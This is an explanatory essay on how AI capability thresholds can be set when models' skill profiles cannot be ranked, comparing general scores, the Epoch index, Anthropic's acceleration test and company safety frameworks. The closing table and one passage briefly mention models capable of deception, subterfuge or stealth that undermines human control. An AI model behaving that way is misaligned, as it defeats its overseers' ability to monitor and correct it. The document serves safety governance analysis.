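# Can AI capability thresholds be stated when models cannot be ranked?

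## What capability thresholds are, and when two models cannot be ranked

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a regulator requires further measures, such as tighter security around a model or limits on who may use it. Most such thresholds appear in frontier safety policies, in which companies that build the most advanced AI set out how they will test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve policies, nine of which have capability thresholds. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

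According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers intend to apply the measures in these policies as their models "become more capable". This phrase implies that models can be ranked from less to more capable, but often they can't. One model may be better at breaking into computer systems while another gives better advice on laboratory work, so neither is simply more capable than the other. A policy that attaches duties to "more capable" models therefore needs another way to determine which models have crossed the threshold.

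### What a capability threshold does

A threshold in a safety policy has an "if-then" structure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two thresholds in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The capability threshold marks abilities that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. Once a model reaches it, the company may study the risk more closely and strengthen its protections. The acceptable deployment threshold then determines whether the company may release the model with those protections in place. Crossing a capability threshold therefore does not itself ban release or show that harm will follow. The Forum argues that setting the threshold in advance keeps companies from spending on safeguards too early or adding them too late.

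Policymakers also set thresholds for other quantities. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give each a different role.

A compute threshold is set on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as posing systemic risk. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better algorithms can put hazardous abilities into smaller models, and some large models have only benign abilities. Koessler and colleagues and the Forum both conclude that compute should be used only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

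A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company first chooses how much risk it will accept, then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards.

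The ranking problem affects some of these more than others. Training compute is a single number, so any two models can be ranked by it. Risk has two parts, likelihood and severity, so a rare disaster and a frequent small loss have no obvious order until someone multiplies the parts to get an expected harm. Capability starts out as many numbers, one for each skill tested.

### Profiles, dominance and incomparability

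A model's capability profile is its list of scores, one for each skill measured. For example, three invented models are scored from 0 to 100 on hacking and biology. Model A has the profile (80, 40), model B has (50, 65) and model C has (85, 70).

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every listed skill and better on at least one. C dominates A because it scores higher on both hacking (85 to 80) and biology (70 to 40), and it dominates B in the same way. Two models are incomparable when each is better than the other on at least one listed skill, so that neither dominates. A and B are incomparable because A leads by 30 points on hacking and B leads by 25 on biology.

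Dominance gives a partial order, which is an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked. The encyclopedia entry *Partially Ordered Sets in Socio-Economic Data Analysis* (2025) gives the formal conditions for the relation "at least as good on every skill". Every profile is at least as good as itself on every skill. If two profiles are each at least as good as the other on every skill, they are the same profile. If C is at least as good as A on every skill, and A is at least as good as a fourth model on every skill, then C is at least as good as the fourth model on every skill. These conditions allow some pairs to be incomparable. If every pair is comparable, the order is a total order, which is what a leaderboard displays.

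Longer lists of skills make incomparability more likely. If the lead on each skill were an independent coin toss, one model would dominate the other in half of all pairs on two skills, but in only one pair in 512 on ten skills. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so real models are comparable far more often than that, but some of the top models are still incomparable. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) analysed people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, collected up to July 2025, and treated coding, mathematics and instruction-following as separate objectives. It found three models that no other model beat on all three objectives.

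Shan and colleagues use a stricter test of dominance than the usual one, requiring the better model to score higher on every skill. The two tests differ only when models tie on a skill. For example, a model scoring (85, 40) on two skills dominates one scoring (80, 40) under the usual definition but not under theirs. They reason that a user who cares only about the second skill has no performance reason to discard either model. The usual definition seems better suited to a safety threshold, since greater hacking ability matters even if biology ability is unchanged.

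### Ties, and differences too small to measure

Incomparable models are not "about equal", because a small improvement to one model breaks a tie but can leave incomparable models incomparable. If two models both have the profile (80, 40), one extra point on either skill makes the improved model dominate the other. But if model A improves from (80, 40) to (81, 41), it is still incomparable with model B at (50, 65).

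Two models may also be hard to rank because the difference between them is too small to measure. One may really be better, but the test has too few questions, or too much noise, to reveal it. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that close ranks on public leaderboards for AI agents often do not support naming a winner. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends giving confidence intervals for ranks instead of the ranks alone. More data would help in these cases, but for A and B it would only make it more certain that each is ahead in some area.

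In practice, cases where each model is better at something get mixed up with cases where no difference was detected, partly because researchers have to count the second kind as something. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed, energy use and peak memory of code from 13 language models. It counted one model as dominating another if the first was significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none, so an undetected difference counted as a tie. On ten demanding programs, GPT-5.4 mini tied with GPT-6 Astra for the fastest code, although its estimated win rate was 31% and Astra's was 72%. GPT-5.4 mini had solved only 24 of the 70 tasks, too few for the tests to separate it from Astra. Every model that shared the top level with Astra did so because the tests found no significant difference on any measure, not because each model was better on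 some measure.

This convention can mislead a safety assessor in two ways. It can make a weak model look level with a strong one, and it can hide a model's real lead on one skill, so that the model appears dominated by another when the two are actually incomparable. "No significant difference" means only that the test did not detect a difference, so it does not show that one model is no more capable than the other.

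### What the weights decide

The obvious way to rank A and B is to average each model's scores. Such an index multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

| Model | Hacking | Biology | Index, equal weights | Index, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 56 |
| B | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 59 |
| C | 85 | 70 | 77.5 | 76 |

Suppose a regulator sets a scalar threshold, meaning a cut-off on a single number, at 58. With equal weights, A meets the threshold and B doesn't. If the regulator moves a tenth of the weight from hacking to biology, the result reverses for A and B, even though neither model has changed. C exceeds the threshold with either set of weights.

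If hacking has weight *w* and biology has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 40 + 40*w* and B scores 65 − 15*w*. The two are equal at *w* = 5/11, or about 0.45. A ranks higher above that weight, and B ranks higher below it. Every incomparable pair has such a switching point, because putting nearly all the weight on a skill where one model leads will put that model ahead. C dominates A, with leads of 5 and 30 points on the two skills, so C's total is higher under any positive weights.

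So any index with positive weights respects dominance, but it also ranks the incomparable pairs, and their order depends on the weights. It also depends on the choice of scale, since doubling the points on the biology test has the same effect as doubling its weight. When the results are grades such as "low", "medium" and "high", even the numbers to be weighted have to be made up. *Exploiting Ordinal Data for Subjective Well-Being Evaluation* (Fattore, Maggino and Arcagni, 2015) makes this objection to the use of averages in social statistics.

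How much this matters for real models depends on the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores should be read, ranks 54 models on ten tests from HELM Lite, a public benchmark suite, once by their average score and once by their weakest score. The two top fives have no model in common. On a newer suite with 22 models, the two rankings agree much better, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fifth to twelfth because of one poor mathematics score. The choice of method matters little in *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use software tools in financial tasks, where several alternative ways of combining the scores swap only the models in eighth and ninth place out of 13. Ranking models by a single index is fairly safe when they differ mainly in overall strength, but becomes arbitrary when they differ mainly in which tasks they do well.

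### A threshold without a ranking

A threshold, though, only has to sort profiles into those that count as over the line and those that do not, so it needs no ranking and therefore no index. A regulator can put both A and B over the line without deciding which is more capable.

The rule needs a set of profiles that count as over the line, and it can hardly do without the condition that gaining capability never takes a model out of that set. If (80, 40) is in the set, then (85, 40) and (80, 60) must be too. Mathematicians call such a set upward closed. The condition is reasonable as long as more ability in any listed skill never lowers the concern. More skill at recognising harmful requests might lower it, in which case that skill would belong with the safeguards instead of on the list.

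An upward-closed set has a convenient short description. With whole-number scores, its minimal members fix it completely. These are the profiles in the set that dominate no other profile in the set, and no two of them are comparable. A model is over the line if it is at least as good, on every skill, as at least one of them. Most familiar rules fit this pattern:

- A disjunctive rule is met if any one listed skill reaches its cut-off. "Hacking at least 75 or biology at least 60" has two minimal profiles, (75, 0) and (0, 60), and it catches A, B and C.
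- A conjunctive rule is met only if every listed skill reaches its cut-off. "Hacking at least 75 and biology at least 60" has one minimal profile, (75, 60), and it catches only C.
- A compensatory rule lets strength on one skill make up for weakness on another. The equal-weight index with a cut at 58 is of this kind, and its minimal profiles are the 85 pairs of scores that add up to 116, from (16, 100) to (100, 16).

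The "or" and "and" rules are vector thresholds, which use several scores without first merging them into one. They can separate models in ways that no weighted index can. Suppose A and B are the minimal profiles and a fourth model, D, scores (60, 60). D is below the threshold because it scores lower than A on hacking and lower than B on biology. But D scores 60 on the index whatever the weights are, and no weighting lifts both A and B above about 58.2. Any index cut-off that catches both A and B therefore catches D as well. Whether D should be caught depends on how dangerous it is, and with a list of profiles the regulator can include or exclude it.

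Social statisticians already set thresholds like this. Fattore and colleagues used survey answers from 39,571 people in Italy, who rated their satisfaction with health, money, family and leisure on a four-point scale. Their line for dissatisfaction consists of two incomparable profiles, one with the lowest score on health and the other with the lowest score on money. Anyone at or below either profile counts as dissatisfied, with no weights involved. (A capability threshold turns the picture upside down, since there the concern is with profiles at or above the line.)

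Many people's answers are incomparable with the profiles on the line, and Fattore and colleagues give these people a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. A safety policy has to either trigger its measures or not, so it cannot leave such cases open for long. If it defines the line by minimal profiles alone, every combination its writers failed to think of falls below the line by default. Listing the profiles removes the need for weights, but someone still has to judge which combinations of abilities are dangerous.

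There are five proposed answers to the ranking problem. The first combines the skills into a single general score with one cut-off, as in a proposal made for the EU. The second, which company policies mostly use, sets a separate threshold in each risk domain, so that nobody has to weigh hacking against biology. In the third, assessors check whether a new model's capabilities go beyond those of a reference model they have already assessed. The fourth sets thresholds for dangerous combinations of capabilities, on the view that some abilities do serious harm only together. The fifth drops fixed thresholds and has people judge each model case by case on all the evidence.

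## The case for one general score

A general score ranks every model on one scale with a single cut-off. Supporters can accept that the score's weights decide the order of incomparable models and still prefer it, because the weights may make little difference in practice and because a law needs a definite answer.

How the tests are weighted matters little if models that do well on one usually do well on the others. This is broadly true of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, ran 33 models on four benchmarks and found that a single dimension accounted for 69% of the variation in scores, compared with about 25% if the benchmarks had been unrelated. Factor-analytic studies of language models have found between one and three dominant factors. If ability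 is largely general, a general score also gives a regulator some information about abilities that nobody has thought to test, which a list of known dangers can't provide. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect more advanced models to be more likely to develop unplanned abilities, such as deception or strategic behaviour, that may carry systemic risk.

A general score is also cheap to produce. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if running it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. They favour public benchmarks, most of which developers run anyway, so a company can calculate its own score and outsiders can check it.

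The legal need is clearest in the EU's AI Act, which attaches extra duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition assumes that models can be compared overall. A model that matches the most advanced ones in mathematics but trails them in biology does not clearly meet or fail the definition, yet its developer has to know which duties apply. Companies make overall comparisons too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its safety assessment by stating that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

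### The proposal to the Joint Research Centre

Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted to express the legal term "high-impact capabilities" as a number. They wrote their proposal for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the views in it are their own. Their worked example uses four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), MATH-level-5 (the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The full proposal adds two sets of longer tasks in software and machine-learning engineering.

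The calculation has five steps:

1. The regulator keeps a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. It standardises each column by subtracting the benchmark's mean, *m*, and dividing by *s*, a measure of how widely the models' scores spread.
3. It finds the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of standardised scores along which the models differ most. This gives each benchmark a weight, *p*.
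4. It scores any new model by adding up *p*(*x* − *m*)/*s* over the benchmarks, where *x* is the model's result on each.
5. It picks a model that it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the cut-off.

Multiplied out for the four benchmarks, with results written as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula is:

Score = 3.27*G* + 2.60*P* + 2.30*L* + 1.98*H* − 5.25

Here *G* is the model's result on GPQA-diamond, *P* its result on MMLU-Pro, *L* its result on MATH-level-5 and *H* its result on HumanEval.

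A model with average results scores 0, and one with perfect results scores 4.90. Purely as an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the borderline model, so the cut-off was its score of 0.99. Eight of the 33 models scored higher.

The second and third components accounted for another 18% and 6% of the variation. The score uses only the first component, so it leaves out almost a third of the variation between models.

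To save money, the proposal puts a tiered screen in front of the formula. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing, and the regulator does not treat it as having high-impact capabilities. The same goes for a model that then scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond or 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass these floors take the remaining tests and get an overall score. (The percentages are illustrative.)

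The formula is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one benchmark can offset a low score on another. The screen adds a conjunctive rule, because a model must first meet every minimum score. A hypothetical specialist model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA-diamond, 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval would fail the screen, even though its formula score of about 2.81 would be higher than those of all but one of the 33 models.

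Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to test how stable the ranking is. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Dropping any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so between 18 and 23 pairs changed order. Dropping two benchmarks gave 0.80 in the worst case, which means 53 pairs changed order. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the scores gave 0.91. When they removed 30 of the 33 models at random, tau averaged 0.81. They concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes, but called the analysis preliminary.

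These tests are more reassuring about the ranking as a whole than about the cut-off. The table runs from models that failed almost every question to the best of early 2025, and most pairs are too far apart to swap places. But a threshold depends on the models near it. The closest model below it, Mistral Large, scored 0.94, and would have crossed it with an extra 1.6 points on GPQA-diamond, which is less than the smallest noise used in the robustness tests.

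The scores are now out of date. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 was a more realistic borderline model, and they recommended revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. They also presented the table as a demonstration with known faults. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of space before it could submit an answer. The table gives Llama 2 7B, a small and much weaker model, a higher mathematics score than OpenAI's o1-preview (73.3% to 73.0%). The Llama score may be an estimate that the team used to fill a missing entry.

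### How the formula ranks incomparable models

The table can still show what a general score does with models that have no natural order. These five are from the top ten:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 95.1 | 2.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.4 | 53.5 | 61.4 | 82.3 | 1.34 |
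| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.94 |

The ten top-scoring models form 45 pairs, and in 19 of them neither model dominates the other. If leads of three points or less count as ties, 13 pairs are still incomparable. Both counts are well below the 39 or so we would expect if independent coin tosses decided which model won each of the four benchmarks, so the scores do rise together. But that is still a lot of incomparable pairs for a method that assumes the models can be ranked. A regulator would also care most about these pairs, since the strongest models are the ones near the threshold.

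In one such pair, both from OpenAI, o3-mini leads o1-preview by 22 points in mathematics and 2 in programming but trails it by 5.5 points on the science questions and 2 on MMLU-Pro. The formula ranks o3-mini higher because of its lead in mathematics. Someone worried about help with biological weapons might reasonably give more weight to the science questions.

The cut-off has the same problem. Four of the eight models above GPT-4o do not dominate it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, is worse than GPT-4o at programming and on MMLU-Pro, but it is above the cut-off because it does better in science and mathematics.

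Each of these verdicts depends on how many points on one benchmark offset a point on another. One point on GPQA-diamond offsets about 1.65 points on HumanEval (3.27 divided by 1.98). Nobody chose this ratio for its bearing on risk. The first principal component weights the four standardised benchmarks almost equally, at between 23% and 26% each, and the rest of the difference comes from dividing by the spread of scores. The 33 models' HumanEval scores were more spread out, partly because a few weak models did very badly, so each HumanEval point counts for less. Including a different set of weak models would change the ratio used to compare the strong ones.

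It is less obvious how much this matters. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a plain average of the four scores as a simpler alternative, and it puts the top ten in the same order as the formula and leaves the same models over the line. But if mathematics gets 29% of the weight instead of 25%, and the other three benchmarks share the rest equally, Mistral Large overtakes GPT-4o and crosses the line. So the broad ranking is stable, but the verdict on a borderline model can depend on a difference in weights that nobody would think worth defending. The average also lets the regulator weight each benchmark by how important it thinks that benchmark is. Those weights would still be debatable, but the regulator would have to defend them.

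### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The formula needs a result for every model on every benchmark, and it stops being useful once the best models approach full marks. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid both problems. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on only four to get a rating. When benchmarks have some models in common, those shared models link the other models, so a 2023 model and a 2026 model can be placed on the same scale without having taken the same tests.

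The index uses item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of test items together. It treats each benchmark as one item. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1, a model should score 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the observed scores. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Those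 two anchors are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, and a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

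Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks jointly, so a model's score may shift when new results for other models come in. If a law set a fixed cut-off on a live index, a model could cross it without having changed. The law would have to freeze one version of the index and replace it periodically as new benchmarks arrived.

### Anthropic's version and the slope ratio

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) relies on general capability in a different way. Its threshold for automated research is met if the company's models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition depends on how fast a score rises rather than on its level. The company must see or expect double the usual rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", and it must be plausible that the automation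 of research is a substantial cause. The usual rate is the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher.

To look for such a change, Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index and described it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plots the scores of its own models over time, keeping only those that set a new record. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 30, this slope ratio would be 2.

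For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models Anthropic used as the breakpoint. With the latest breakpoint, the second line is fitted to very few models. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower the new model's score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which left wide error bars. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates using Epoch's public index put Mythos on the existing trend.

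The measured ratio was near or above the policy's factor of two, but Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It had interviewed its staff and traced the gains to human research. A survey suggested that staff were about four times as productive with the model, but the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, because research also needs computing power. It added that the slope reflects the tools used to build Mythos Preview, and so can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. The index had prompted this closer look, but Anthropic gave the most weight to day-to-day experience, in which the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

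By November 2026 the question was harder to settle. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

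A threshold of exactly two falls inside nearly all of these ranges. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the awkward result. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

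Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not cross the threshold for automated research either. METR (2026) tested the model before release and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision, citing METR's estimate of the acceleration. Both views can be right because the policy's two conditions are separate, and only the second concerns the rate of progress.

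### Whether the scale has equal units

A test for doubled progress needs a scale on which every point is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no such scale exists for AI.

The central objection is that the index's units come from an assumption. Under the logistic curve, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and moving from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The method also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles or biology. Without that assumption, the data show which models are ahead but not by how much.

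The same progress can look steady or accelerating depending on the scale. METR's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes successfully on half of its attempts. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this horizon. Suppose a company's best model gains five points every year, which is steady progress on the index. Its horizon might go from one hour to two, then four, then eight. Measured in hours, each year's gain is double the one before, so someone looking for a doubled rate of progress would find it every year.

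Real figures show the same oddity. The essay cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability in equal units, that single version update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Few people would accept that, but this doesn't show that the index has the right spacing.

Epoch AI replies that the index is linear by design. In its view, neither a value nor a slope means anything alone, but a change in slope still indicates faster or slower progress. This is partly right. The ratio between two slopes does not depend on where zero lies or on the size of a point, since both cancel out. But it does depend on whether a point at the top of the scale represents the same amount of progress as a point lower down, which is the matter in dispute.

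A better reply is to check whether different measures agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted trends to four of them. Three showed strong evidence of a speed-up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. The essay argues that all three may share a distortion, because benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and many test the multi-step reasoning at which newer models excel. It calls this explanation "far from conclusive". It also acknowledges that replacing the logistic curve with another would barely change the broad picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

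Anthropic's policy offers part of another answer by defining double the rate as two years of baseline progress in one. If the company normally gets three times the computing power and three times the efficiency each year, its "effective scaleup" is ninefold a year, and a doubled rate would mean something like 81-fold. Multiples of computing power have a natural unit, but applying the definition still requires knowing where the old trend would have led after two years, which nobody can observe. Extending the trend means drawing a straight line on some scale, which again requires an assumption about units.

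The objection is therefore strong against a threshold on the rate of progress, at least when the measured rate is close to the threshold. It has almost no force against a fixed cut-off such as GPT-4o's score, because stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the same models above the cut-off as long as their order stays the same. A regulator that wants to use a general score would do better to set a threshold on the score itself than on how fast it rises.

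### Two models level on the index

Even a perfectly spaced scale could hide differences that matter. Suppose two models both score 155 on the general index, but one scores 165 on the cyber index and the other 145. Epoch AI scales its domain indices to the same level as the general one, so the first model does as well on cyber tests as a typical model with a general score of 165, and the second does as well as a typical model at 145. A general cut-off would put both models on the same side of the line, whether it was set at 150 or 160.

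An index that summarizes dozens of benchmarks can be accurate on average and still be far off on any particular kind of work, so such a gap would not mean that the index is wrong. But safety thresholds concern particular kinds of work, such as planning a cyberattack or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. A hidden gap there would be tolerable if the score were used only to choose which models to examine further, but much less so if it were used to choose which safeguards they need.

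### A general score as a first screen

The modest version of the case uses general ability only to decide which models need specific tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers some way behind the leaders, starts with cheap benchmarks of general ability, such as question-answering, mathematics and programming. The cut-offs are set conservatively below the best results of early 2024. The developer also runs cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and checks that it has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data. If the model stays below every cut-off, the developer can treat it as safe to release with respect to catastrophic risk. If it reaches any cut-off, the developer evaluates it thoroughly for particular dangerous abilities and uses those results to determine the safeguards.

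METR's general screen is a list of scores, and a high enough score on any one of them triggers it, so there is no need to decide how much mathematics should count relative to programming. This rule errs towards flagging too many models, whereas the tiered screen in the proposal to the Joint Research Centre errs towards missing them, because one low score is enough to end the inquiry. The invented specialist with 64% on MMLU-Pro would escape the tiered screen, but its mathematics or programming score would almost certainly trigger METR's. METR's rule seems better for a first screen, because a false alarm leads only to a round of testing, while a missed model gets no further examination.

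A single composite score could also serve as the screen if the cut-off were low enough. The exact weights would then matter less, because most models with any serious strength would exceed the cut-off under any sensible weighting. An extremely specialized model could still fall below it, which is a reason to keep some domain tests in the screen, as METR does. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their score alone should determine which models pose systemic risk, and they recommend that any policy using it be ready to switch to better methods.

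Training compute is the crudest general score, and EU law already uses it. The AI Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold has high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that capability also depends heavily on the quality of the training data, which compute does not measure. They consider benchmark results potentially more robust. METR's template uses compute to decide when to test again. Once a model has crossed one of the first cut-offs, the developer repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. Developers can forecast compute, so they know before training begins whether a model will be large enough to require the tests.

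## The case for a separate threshold in each risk domain

Companies argue for domain thresholds on the grounds that each severe harm depends on particular abilities. A company worried that its model might help someone build a biological weapon needs to know how much the model would help with that, not how good it is at mathematics or overall. With a separate threshold for each harm, nobody has to decide whether a model that is good at hacking is "more capable" than one that is good at biology.

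Safeguards are often specific to one domain too. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing to prevent cyberattacks, so a model that is dangerous in only one of these fields needs only the filter for that field. Anthropic's first policy used safety levels to classify both models and safeguards. Its October 2024 revision used the levels only for safeguards, so that the company could match safeguards to "specific capabilities, rather than broad model categories".

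Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk domain and sets thresholds for it only if the domain meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the ability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be something people could not already cause at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. And it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

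In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then sets each "critical capability level" at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths.

### What the lines say and what they trigger

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, Google's framework of April 2026 and OpenAI's framework of April 2025, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026.

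| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two lines: significant help for people with basic technical training; a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole process without people | Critical level: enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale. A lower "tracked" level covers significant harm. Both include nuclear and radiological weapons |
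| Cyberattacks | No line | High: automating operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devising and executing novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Critical level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research | Two critical levels: AI progress substantially faster than in the past; full automation of any team's work at similar cost |
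| Misaligned models | Systems that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge | No tracked domain, but research continues | Tracked level: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the model might significantly undermine human control |
| Manipulation | No line | No line | Critical level, marked as exploratory |

The companies do not agree on which domains to include. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although it is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports an emerging consensus on core cyber thresholds among member firms. Only Google has a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

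The companies also word their thresholds differently. OpenAI mostly describes tasks, while Google mostly describes harm. Applying Google's cyber threshold requires estimating how much more damage attackers would do with the model's help, so it is partly a risk threshold. A threshold based on tasks is easier to test, but the company has to be right about which tasks lead to severe harm. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do, so a model with no access to sensitive assets does not meet it, whatever its test scores.

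At OpenAI, a High rating in any domain requires tighter security around the model. In biology and cyber, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. In cyber, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the tighter security. If a model is rated Critical in any of the three domains, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

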